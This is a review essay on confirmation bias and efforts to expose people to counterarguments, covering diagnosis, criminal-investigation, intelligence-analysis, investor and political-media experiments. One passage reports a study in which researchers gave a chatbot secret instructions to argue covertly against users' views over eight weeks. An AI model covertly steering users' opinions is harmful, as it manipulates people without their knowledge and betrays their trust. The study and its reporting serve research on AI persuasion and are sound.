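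Participants then saw short summaries of 12 more pieces of information, six pointing to each diagnosis. In one, the patient's statements about death supported depression, and in another, his memory problems hinted at Alzheimer's. Participants could ask for the full text of as many items as they liked before making a final diagnosis. Mendel and colleagues called a search confirming if someone asked for more items supporting the preliminary diagnosis than opposing it, disconfirming if they asked for more opposing items, and balanced if the numbers were equal.

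| Type of search | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis | Students | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 10 | 70% | 19 | 63% |
| Balanced | 32 | 47% | 33 | 27% |
| Disconfirming | 33 | 27% | 23 | 26% |

On average, the psychiatrists asked for more items against their preliminary diagnosis (4.6) than in favour of it (3.8), so as a group they did not show the usual preference for agreeing material. Even so, 41% of them reached the wrong diagnosis, which affected the treatment they recommended. None of the psychiatrists who settled on depression suggested a drug for dementia, while 93% of those who settled on Alzheimer's did.

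The table doesn't show that confirming searches caused the mistakes, because participants chose how to search. A psychiatrist who felt from the start that something didn't fit might have both requested more contrary items and been readier to change the diagnosis. Participants also requested items one at a time. If they read each item before requesting the next, some may have changed their minds early and then looked for more signs of Alzheimer's. These participants would have been confirming their new view, but the researchers would have classified their search as disconfirming.

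Only ten psychiatrists made a confirming search. Seven of them reached the wrong diagnosis, compared with 24 of the other 65, a difference that could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08). The pattern is clearer when psychiatrists and students are analysed together. The odds of a correct diagnosis were then about three times as high after a balanced search as after a confirming one, and seven times as high after a disconfirming one.

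The materials also favoured people who read evidence against their first diagnosis. The summaries supported both diagnoses equally, but the full items contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression. Nearly everyone also started out wrong, as in the experiments that steer people into a poor first choice, so there were almost no correct diagnoses for contrary evidence to overturn. Mendel and colleagues acknowledge that searching for disconfirming evidence could lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. They sensibly recommend a balanced search instead, but their experiment could not test that advice.

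Confirming searches can't explain most of the mistakes, even if they caused some. Of the 31 psychiatrists who were wrong at the end, 24 had made a balanced or disconfirming search. If the ten confirming searchers had been wrong only as often as the disconfirming ones, about 27 psychiatrists would have been wrong instead of 31. Participants who asked for six items or fewer also had less than half the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with those who asked for more.

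### Prompting clinicians to consider alternatives

Mendel and colleagues reviewed studies that warned doctors about bias or prompted them to consider other diagnoses before settling on one, and they describe the results as contradictory. They also discuss training that teaches doctors where particular errors tend to occur and how to check for them, which critics consider insufficiently tested. Computer systems that help with diagnosis have a better record. They improved doctors' performance in several studies, but some researchers think they take too long for everyday use.

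*On the use of positive test strategies when diagnosing mental disorders* (Van der Heijden, Cefo and colleagues, 2022) looked at what clinicians ask when they have a diagnosis in mind. The researchers recruited 86 people at a Dutch mental health hospital, mostly psychiatrists, psychologists and trainees. For one written case, participants wrote up to ten questions to help them reach a diagnosis. For another, they picked up to 15 questions from a list of 100.

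When clinicians wrote their own questions, they wrote an average of 5.7 that were likely to support their favoured diagnosis and 2.1 that might count against it. When they picked questions from a list, the share of disconfirming questions rose from 23% to 40%. The share of confirming questions stayed at about 60%, so the extra disconfirming questions seem to have replaced neutral ones, such as a question about primary school. Experienced supervisors picked more disconfirming questions from the list than trainees and junior staff (48% compared with 34%), but the two groups hardly differed when they wrote their own.

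It is unclear how much of this change the list caused, because the two cases differed and everyone saw them in the same order. The researchers also did not measure whether the diagnoses were correct, so the results do not show whether asking more disconfirming questions led to better diagnoses.

A confirming question is also less one-sided than an article that agrees with the reader. One of the researchers' examples, for suspected narcissistic personality disorder, is "Do you long for admiration?" If the patient says no, the clinician has some evidence against the diagnosis. Counting such questions may therefore exaggerate how much clinicians avoid contrary evidence.

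### Naming a suspect too early

Detectives, like doctors, often form a theory while evidence is still coming in. Overcoming Bias' *The Butler Did It, of Course!* describes two experiments on this by Barbara O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth. In the first, participants read a police file on a murder and said halfway through who they thought had done it. Nearly all named the obvious suspect. The second half of the file introduced a stronger suspect, but people still tended to suspect the first one.

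In the second experiment, participants had to give reasons why their suspect might be innocent, which reduced the bias. This exercise is a form of considering the opposite, applied to a task in which new evidence keeps arriving. But the later evidence pointed to someone else, so the experiment couldn't show whether the exercise would also make people doubt a sound case.

An investigator's job can also make counterarguments harder to appreciate. *A Recipe for Bias* (O'Brien, 2009) reports two experiments in which people reviewed a homicide file. Before they began, O'Brien told them how the researchers would judge their performance, and she varied this at random. People who expected to be judged on how persuasively they could argue for a suspect's guilt found the evidence against that suspect more convincing than other participants did.

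This goes further than the experiment in which partisan lawyers passed on only the facts that suited their client. Those lawyers may have known their selection was one-sided, whereas O'Brien's participants seem to have persuaded themselves. American prosecutors must give the defence any potentially material evidence that is inconsistent with guilt, so a court may depend on them to notice counterarguments to their own case. O'Brien argues that it is unrealistic to expect people who are building a case to switch easily to judging it fairly. An employer could reduce this problem by having someone else decide which evidence to disclose.

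### Scoring evidence against every explanation

Intelligence analysts have a formal method for dealing with contrary evidence, and researchers have tested it several times. Analysts plausibly need one. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, in which pairs of army intelligence analysts judged which of three routes an enemy would take, then received three batches of 15 reports. Each batch contained three reports supporting each of the two likeliest routes and nine neutral ones, so the evidence for those two stayed even. The analysts' confidence tended to rise anyway. They usually recognised which reports contradicted their judgement, but gave those reports less weight and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

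Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the former CIA officer Richards Heuer developed, is supposed to prevent this. The analyst draws a table with a column for every possible explanation and a row for every piece of evidence. In each cell, she marks how consistent the evidence is with the explanation. She then removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, and chooses the one with the least evidence against it. Finally, she checks how much her conclusion depends on particular assumptions and lists future events that would support or undermine it.

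ACH's rule for choosing an explanation ignores how likely each one was to begin with, so it can favour the less likely one. Suppose money is missing from a shop's till, and nine in ten such shortages are counting errors and the rest are theft. All the shortages happened on the manager's shifts, a pattern that is three times as likely if he is stealing than if the cause is counting errors. The pattern counts against counting errors and nothing counts against theft, so ACH favours theft. But the odds of theft have risen only from 1:9 to 3:9, which leaves a 75% chance that the cause is counting errors.

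Cheikes and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked in intelligence. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008) later published the experiment in a journal. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence, in four batches, about an explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa* in 1989. They divided 100 points among three explanations: a loading error, static electricity and sabotage by a crew member. Half the participants filled in an ACH table as they read, while the others rated the evidence only at the end.

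Participants gave more weight to new evidence when it supported explanations they already believed. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their ratings of the next batch of evidence was 0.36 without analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) and 0.28 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants hardly ever mistook evidence against an explanation for evidence supporting it, or the reverse.

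ACH seemed to help people with no intelligence experience, whose correlation was 0.77 without the method and 0.19 with it. But the comparison included only 12 people, and the statistical test treated nine observations from each as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Among experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could measure bias but not accuracy. Cheikes and colleagues also mention a 1999 test in which ACH helped analysts find the correct answer to one problem but not to another.

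Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to receive half a day of ACH training either before or after a task with a known best answer. The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man probably belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46% and the next most likely 31%.

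| | Analysts using ACH | Untrained analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of how informative each clue was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

ACH made analysts pay more attention to which clues were informative, but they often neglected the sizes of the tribes, on which the method gives no guidance. That mattered because an analyst who interpreted all the clues correctly but ignored the sizes would have judged the correct tribe about as likely as the smallest one.

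With groups this small, the results are compatible with ACH raising the share of correct choices by nearly 30 percentage points or lowering it by nearly 25. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each tribe, so the experiment tested ACH as people use it after brief training. It also gave everyone the four possible answers, so it couldn't show whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Sixteen of the untrained analysts drew a table like ACH's without being asked.

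Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that analysts in the same experiment gave for each tribe. The ACH group was slightly less accurate than the untrained group. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts reduced the average error by 61%. An organisation with several analysts on a problem could do this without changing how they think.

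Martha Whitesmith tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the British Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The method had no significant effect on how many people showed confirmation bias, but by her own calculation the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. These small experiments do not rule out a modest benefit, but they give little reason to require analysts to use ACH.

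*On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (Paulus, Fathi and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise about an epidemic, carried out with experienced crisis workers. The analysts sometimes noticed that their data were biased but failed to correct them because they prioritised quick results. Decision makers then relied on the analysts' reports, and confirmation bias helped the early conclusions persist. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that a counterargument may achieve little if nobody has time to follow it up.

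### Investors who follow people like themselves

Investors have a strong reason to seek the truth, since they lose money when they are wrong. On StockTwits, a social network for investors, users can mark their posts as bullish (expecting a price to rise) or bearish (expecting it to fall). *Echo Chambers* (Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins, 2021) analysed 33 million such posts by about 400,000 users between 2013 and 2020. The researchers recorded a user's view of a stock on one day and then checked whom that user started following. Following someone is a choice about what to read, because it puts that person's later posts in the user's newsfeed.

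In the 50 days after a bullish post, a user followed an average of 0.37 more people who were bullish on the same stock, compared with 0.08 after a bearish post. Likewise, users followed more additional bears after a bearish post than after a bullish one. The pattern remained in comparisons of users who posted about the same stock on the same day. It was about half as strong in comparisons of one user's bullish and bearish posts about the same stock at different times, so part of it seems to reflect lasting differences between users.

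These choices affected what people saw. Counting each person they followed once a day, about 95% of the opinions in bulls' newsfeeds were bullish, compared with 65% in bears'. Bears followed like-minded people but still saw mostly bullish opinions, because around 80% of marked posts on the site were bullish.

The bias was about 70% as strong among users who described themselves as professionals as among users who gave no experience level. Users who mentioned having just traded a stock were two to three times as likely to follow like-minded people as users with the same view who mentioned no trade. By contrast, in the laboratory studies that Hart and colleagues pooled, having a stake in the outcome made little difference. Perhaps buying a stock commits people to a view more than it motivates them to be accurate.

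Cookson and colleagues then measured stocks' returns relative to the market over five trading days, starting two days after a user posted about them. Returns were 1.9 percentage points lower after bullish posts than after bearish ones, so users were, on average, wrong about which stocks would do better. The gap was 2.3 points for users who had seen only one side's posts about the stock in the previous 30 days, and about 1.4 points for users who had seen an even mixture. Over ten days, the gaps were 3.2 and 1.7 points. Allowing for users' stated experience hardly changed the difference.

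People with mixed newsfeeds were therefore less wrong, but still wrong on average. CU Boulder also reports that the researchers couldn't see users' trades, so the figures describe how the stocks performed rather than what anyone earned. Someone who bought a stock to keep for ten years might have made a good decision even if its price fell that week.

One-sided newsfeeds may not have caused the worse returns. When almost everyone on the site is excited about a stock, most newsfeeds about it will be bullish whoever people follow, and an overexcited market may then fall. The researchers controlled for recent returns and Google searches, but this may not fully account for such excitement. Newsfeeds can also be one-sided by chance, especially short ones. If 80% of posts are bullish, two posts picked at random will agree 68% of the time. In one of the researchers' comparisons, 51% of users had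 a one-sided set of posts, compared with the 38% expected by chance alone.

### What would happen if someone added the other side

Records of real behaviour can show that selective exposure persists among professionals and when money is at stake. They are less useful for predicting what would happen if StockTwits put opposing posts in everyone's newsfeed. Users who already have mixed newsfeeds may weigh both sides carefully, while bullish users who have avoided bearish posts might dismiss them when they appear.

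Observational studies are more informative when contrary evidence reaches people whether or not they look for it, as a change in a share price does. Cookson and colleagues found that when a stock fell in the days after a user's bullish post, that user became less likely to follow more bulls over the next few weeks. Bears responded similarly when a stock rose. But around earnings announcements, which also bring new information, users' preference for following like-minded people was nearly twice as strong as usual.

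Cookson and colleagues suggest that adding posts from the other side might weaken echo chambers, as contrary price movements do. But a fall in price is direct evidence that a bull was wrong, at least in the short run, while a bearish post is only someone's opinion. To test the idea, a site could add opposing posts to the newsfeeds of a randomly chosen half of its users, then compare the two halves' later trades and returns, separately for users whose first view was right and those whose first view was wrong.

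## Field experiments with news, social media and public deliberation

Several research teams have run experiments like the one StockTwits could run, mostly with political news. For weeks or months, they added more opposing views to what people got from television, social media feeds or chatbots. Participants went on with their daily lives and could usually ignore the new material.

### Access, encouragement and the news feed

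The simplest approach is to make the other side available and let people find it. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this in China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a research brief from Stanford University, the experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 with 1,400 university students in Beijing. Some students received 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing the censorship, and others did not. Some of those with access also received four months of encouragement to visit blocked Western news sites.

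Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. Students who were also encouraged to read it did, and they kept reading after the encouragement stopped. They had probably skipped this news earlier because they didn't know what they were missing, not because they disliked it, since people usually drop something they dislike once nobody is prompting them. In the American Economic Association's summary of the experiment, Yang concludes that "we need to tell people where to look."

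The reading also taught students more about current events and made them more pessimistic about China's economy and more sceptical of the government. According to a summary of Chen and Yang's figures by Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, access with encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 56th across all outcomes combined. Students passed on only a little of what they had learned to others.

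News appears among friends' posts on Facebook, so users don't have to look for it. In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2020) used this to test a much lighter form of encouragement. Levy recruited 37,494 Americans through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018. At the end of a survey, some saw buttons for subscribing to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, others saw buttons for up to four conservative ones, such as Fox News, and a control group saw none. Subscribing was free and Levy paid nobody to do it, but about half of those who received an offer subscribed to at least one outlet.

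Levy could track both the feeds and the web browsing of a small part of the sample. Over the next two weeks, people offered opposing outlets saw about 31 extra posts from them and visited the outlets' websites about 3.0 times, compared with 1.7 times in the control group. They clicked on links from their new subscriptions as readily as on links from other news outlets in the same position in the feed. The change in the slant of what people read shrank over time, but Levy could still detect it after 12 weeks.

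This is good evidence that a small prompt can make people's reading less one-sided. It also suggests that much one-sided reading is passive, because people read what is in front of them and make little effort to return to their previous mix of reading.

However, people offered opposing outlets saw only 31 extra posts from them in the two weeks. Their feeds normally held more than 2,300 posts, so these made up little more than one in 80. People offered agreeing outlets saw 64 extra posts in the same period, about twice as many. Levy found that Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from opposing outlets even when they had subscribed to those outlets, probably because it predicts what users want from their past clicks.

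### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, paid people to make a far bigger change. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN, which leans liberal. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), 92% of the participants were Republicans, and on average they reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week.

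All 763 participants had said they were willing to watch another channel for money. The researchers randomly chose 304 of them and offered $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings from 31 August to 25 September 2020, two months before the presidential election. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that this group watched an average of 5.8 hours a week, which would have earned them about $350 each. The researchers paid them only if they passed quizzes on the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

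The two channels covered different events. CNN focused on the severity of the COVID-19 pandemic and President Trump's handling of it, and treated voting by mail sympathetically. Fox focused on racial protests and said little about how much higher infection rates were in the United States than elsewhere.

Three days after the payments ended, the people who had watched CNN were less likely than the other 459 to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more likely to support voting by post. They were also less likely to think that activists would shoot more police officers if Joe Biden won, and they rated COVID-19 as a more important issue. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports shifts of 6 and 7 points on individual questions.

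Attitudes less closely related to the news moved less. Broockman and Kalla, interviewed by Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describe a 3-point drop on a scale of how warmly people felt towards Trump. Views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. Participants did not come to like CNN, but they became more likely to doubt that Fox would tell them if Trump did something bad (by 0.20 standard deviations).

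On average, these viewers moved towards what CNN reported, even though they had heard Trump attack CNN for years and so were good candidates for backfire. The experiment included only people who had agreed to watch another channel if paid. Random assignment came after they agreed, so the comparison between the groups is fair, but viewers who would have refused the offer might have reacted differently.

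It is harder to say whether participants ended up better informed. They corrected some false beliefs but learned less of the information favourable to conservatives that Fox was covering. Broockman and Kalla point out that CNN covered Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations far less than Fox did. To measure accuracy fairly, researchers would need a quiz with equal numbers of questions on the stories each channel neglected. The experiment also can't separate the effect of watching more CNN from that of watching less Fox, because participants did both.

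Lempinen reports that two months later most participants had given up CNN and gone back to their old opinions. Kalla, in Yale Alumni Magazine, calls the later data inconclusive. The reported return to Fox contrasts with the behavior of the students in Beijing, who went on reading foreign news. Perhaps the students had discovered something new, while the Fox viewers already knew about CNN and had watched it only because they were paid.

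### Republicans who followed a liberal account

The experiment that people most often cite as proof that opposing views harden opinion took place on Twitter in late 2017. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who visited the site at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, telling them that it would repost 24 messages a day but not what kind. The account reposted conservatives for Democrats and liberals for Republicans. The researchers also paid participants to answer weekly questions about the messages.

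The outcome was people's opinions on ten policy issues, measured on a seven-point scale. In the table, positive numbers mean a shift towards a person's own side compared with people who received no offer. The ranges are calculated from the published test statistics.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the offer | 64.9% | 57.2% |
| Average shift among everyone who got the offer | 0.02 (p = 0.45) | 0.12 (p = 0.008) |
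| Likely range of that shift (95%) | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Estimated shift among people who followed the account all month | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Estimated shift among people who answered every question correctly | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The hardening among Republicans is unlikely to be due to chance, and the comparison group makes it better evidence than the self-reports in the capital punishment study. There is no good evidence of hardening among Democrats. However, the gap between the parties (0.10 points) is of borderline statistical significance, so it is too early to conclude that conservatives react differently from liberals.

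The estimates in the bottom row rise as the definition of compliance gets stricter because Bail and colleagues attributed the average change in the whole group to the people who complied. A stricter definition leaves fewer people to share that change, so each person's share is larger. The rise is therefore not evidence that Republicans who paid more attention hardened more. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans who got the offer answered every question correctly, and the figure of 0.60 would be right only if the others, including those who had read most of the messages, had not changed at all. The safest estimate is 0.12 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation.

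It may also matter who sent the messages. The accounts reposted politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaigning groups, and Bail and colleagues note that such sources are more polarized than ordinary voters. Many of the messages were presumably meant to please the sender's own supporters, not to persuade opponents. If some were scornful, the result would fit Velez and Liu's finding that hostile arguments can increase commitment. Bail and colleagues also can't rule out that Republicans were reacting to more politics of any kind, or to seeing more women and members of ethnic minorities. Researchers could test these explanations by having other groups follow ordinary people from the opposing party, or politicians from their own.

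*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that Levy's participants, by contrast, received the other side's news from established outlets. After two months, people offered opposing outlets were slightly less hostile to the other party than people offered agreeing ones. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations among everyone who got an offer and 0.06 among those who subscribed because of it. The second figure is equivalent to narrowing the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about one degree on a 100-degree scale.

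Levy found no effect on political opinions, whereas Bail and colleagues found that they hardened. Neither experiment found that opinions became more moderate. News outlets may provoke people less than politicians do, but the experiments also used different websites, payments and amounts of exposure, so who sent the messages is only one possible explanation for the different results.

### Showing people less of their own side

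A social media company could also change the balance by showing users less content that agrees with their views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month test of this on 23,377 American users during the 2020 election. The users had agreed to take part in a study but did not know whether the researchers had altered their feeds. Facebook's owner, Meta, helped run the experiment but could not block publication of the results.

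The researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed. These sources then supplied 36% of posts, compared with 54% in normal feeds. The eight main measures of attitudes and beliefs, including hostility to the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims, showed no clear change. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure.

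This is strong evidence about the feed but weak evidence about counterarguments, because most of the posts that moved up were not from the other side. The share from opposing sources rose only from 21% to 28%, or about 16 more posts a day. Most Facebook posts are about everyday matters such as family and hobbies, and about 7% of those in a typical user's feed are political. If that holds for the extra 16, people saw about one more political post a day from the other side.

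Users also partly compensated for seeing fewer like-minded posts. They were more likely to react to or share each one they did see, and less likely to react to or share each opposing post. Levy's participants had chosen their new subscriptions, which may be why they engaged with them more willingly.

### Hints over eight weeks and one open conversation

Chatbots give companies a newer way to present counterarguments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared frequent use of a chatbot that argued covertly with a single conversation in which it argued openly. The researchers built the chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for ordinary tasks such as planning trips. After four weeks, they randomly divided the voters into three groups.

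For the next eight weeks, one group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had a normal chatbot. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their position, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

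| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's side (standard deviations) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The covert arguments failed partly because users seldom encountered them. The researchers had expected nearly every user in the covert group to see at least one, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end 60% of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Users whose chatbot argued for it averaged 3.0 such conversations, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against it.

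The covert arguments' limited reach only partly explains their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments shifted the views of people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, which is twice the average for the whole group but a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users who were more likely to give the chatbot an opening had more than twice as many of these conversations as those who were least likely to, but their views shifted no further.

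Timing could also explain some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks earlier. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which praised it. The users' views became more favourable by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that shift remained three weeks later. Even if the effect of the open conversation faded at that rate, it would still be several times larger than the effect of the covert arguments.

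Neither method backfired on average, though the researchers had deliberately chosen an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

The 21-point figure applies only if everyone has the conversation, and few people seem to start one on their own. Velez and colleagues cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections or voting.

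### Quantity, attention and consent

These experiments differ so much in what people received that it makes little sense to average their results.

| Experiment | What people received | What they had agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Levy | about 31 extra opposing posts in two weeks | a free subscription, which about half accepted |
| Nyhan and colleagues | about 16 more posts a day from opposing sources for three months | a study that might change their feed |
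| Bail and colleagues | 24 reposts a day for a month | $11 to follow an account of unknown politics |
| Broockman and Kalla | 5.8 hours of CNN a week for four weeks | $15 an hour to watch it |
| Velez and colleagues, covert | about two or three brief arguments in eight weeks | paid use of a chatbot that might try to persuade them |
| Velez and colleagues, open | one conversation | a chat as part of a paid survey |

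Showing people more material did not reliably persuade them more. A single conversation moved people much further than thousands of altered posts did. The clearest movement towards the other side came in the two experiments where people had to pay attention in order to pass a quiz or reply to the chatbot. But attention can't be the whole explanation, because the Twitter experiment also had quizzes, and Republicans in it moved further from the other side.

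Payment helps researchers learn what happens when people consider the other side, but they learn less from the results about what would happen without payment. An employer who wants the shop owner to hear objections to her manager can easily arrange it by putting half an hour in her diary. A website can only suggest that its users read opposing news, so its results are likely to be closer to Levy's.

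### Citizens who deliberate

Public deliberation requires more attention from participants than the news and social media experiments do. In a citizens' panel, organisers invite a cross-section of residents, give them balanced information on a local question, and have them discuss it in small groups with a moderator. Participants often learn a good deal and change their opinions, and researchers have generally not seen them polarize. It would be useful if they also became more willing to read opposing arguments.

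In May 2020, the Finnish city of Turku held a panel on traffic in its centre. The organisers wrote to 12,000 randomly chosen residents, and 171 took part. They met online for three hours in groups of 5 to 11, under rules that required them to justify their views and listen to others. Before and after the panel, they looked at eight headlines about private cars, four in favour and four against, and said which articles they were willing to read.

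Opinions became more critical of cars during the discussions, but the choice of articles did not become more balanced. On an index from −8 to 8, where positive scores mean a preference for headlines that matched the person's opinion, the average was 1.01 before the panel and 1.05 afterwards. The published test statistic suggests that a fall of more than about 0.4 is unlikely, so the panel could have removed up to two fifths of the bias without the researchers noticing. People with more extreme opinions chose more one-sidedly, both before and after the panel. The amount of disagreement in someone's group made no clear difference.

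The study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so the change in opinion could have had other causes, such as the briefing material that everyone received. Only 1.4% of the people invited volunteered, and they were probably more open to discussion than most. Since even they showed no detectable improvement, a less willing group probably wouldn't either.

People's goals in a discussion may matter more than how much disagreement they hear. In a 2016 experiment by Villarroel and co-workers, people who chatted online to reach agreement showed less confirmation bias in a later test, but people who tried to persuade each other did not. The Turku panel had neither aim. If panels expose people to a wider range of views but don't lead them to seek out that range themselves, a city that wants balanced opinions on its next traffic plan will have to provide balanced information again.

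### Votes, savings and plans to leave

Most of these results concern what people think rather than what they do. Levy recorded real behaviour by counting website visits, but that behaviour is reading, so it is evidence of a less biased search, not of a better decision.

Voting is the obvious decision for political experiments to measure. Broockman and Kalla found that watching CNN made participants more critical of Trump, but they found no effect on how participants voted in the 2020 presidential election. People can think less of a candidate and still prefer him to the alternative. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects on votes. If about 90% of participants voted for Trump, a simple comparison of the groups would miss a difference of four percentage points more than half the time. Nyhan and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found no clear effect on a combined measure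 of votes and opinions of the candidates. Their estimate leaned slightly toward more partisan choices.

The 21-point shift in the chatbot experiment is a change in survey answers, not in votes. Velez and colleagues counted each supportive answer to a question about a $1,500 payment as a vote in an imaginary referendum. In a real campaign, people would have weeks to forget the conversation and hear replies to it.

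Chen and Yang have the best evidence that reading the other side can change important choices. Students who received access and encouragement were more likely to plan on graduate school abroad and to report having taken money out of the stock market. Selling shares is a real decision, but the researchers had to rely on students' own reports of it, and students may not follow through on plans to study abroad.

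The students' choices fit their new beliefs about China's economy, so the new information seems to have affected their decisions as well as their survey answers. Whether they decided well would depend on how the shares and their careers then turned out.
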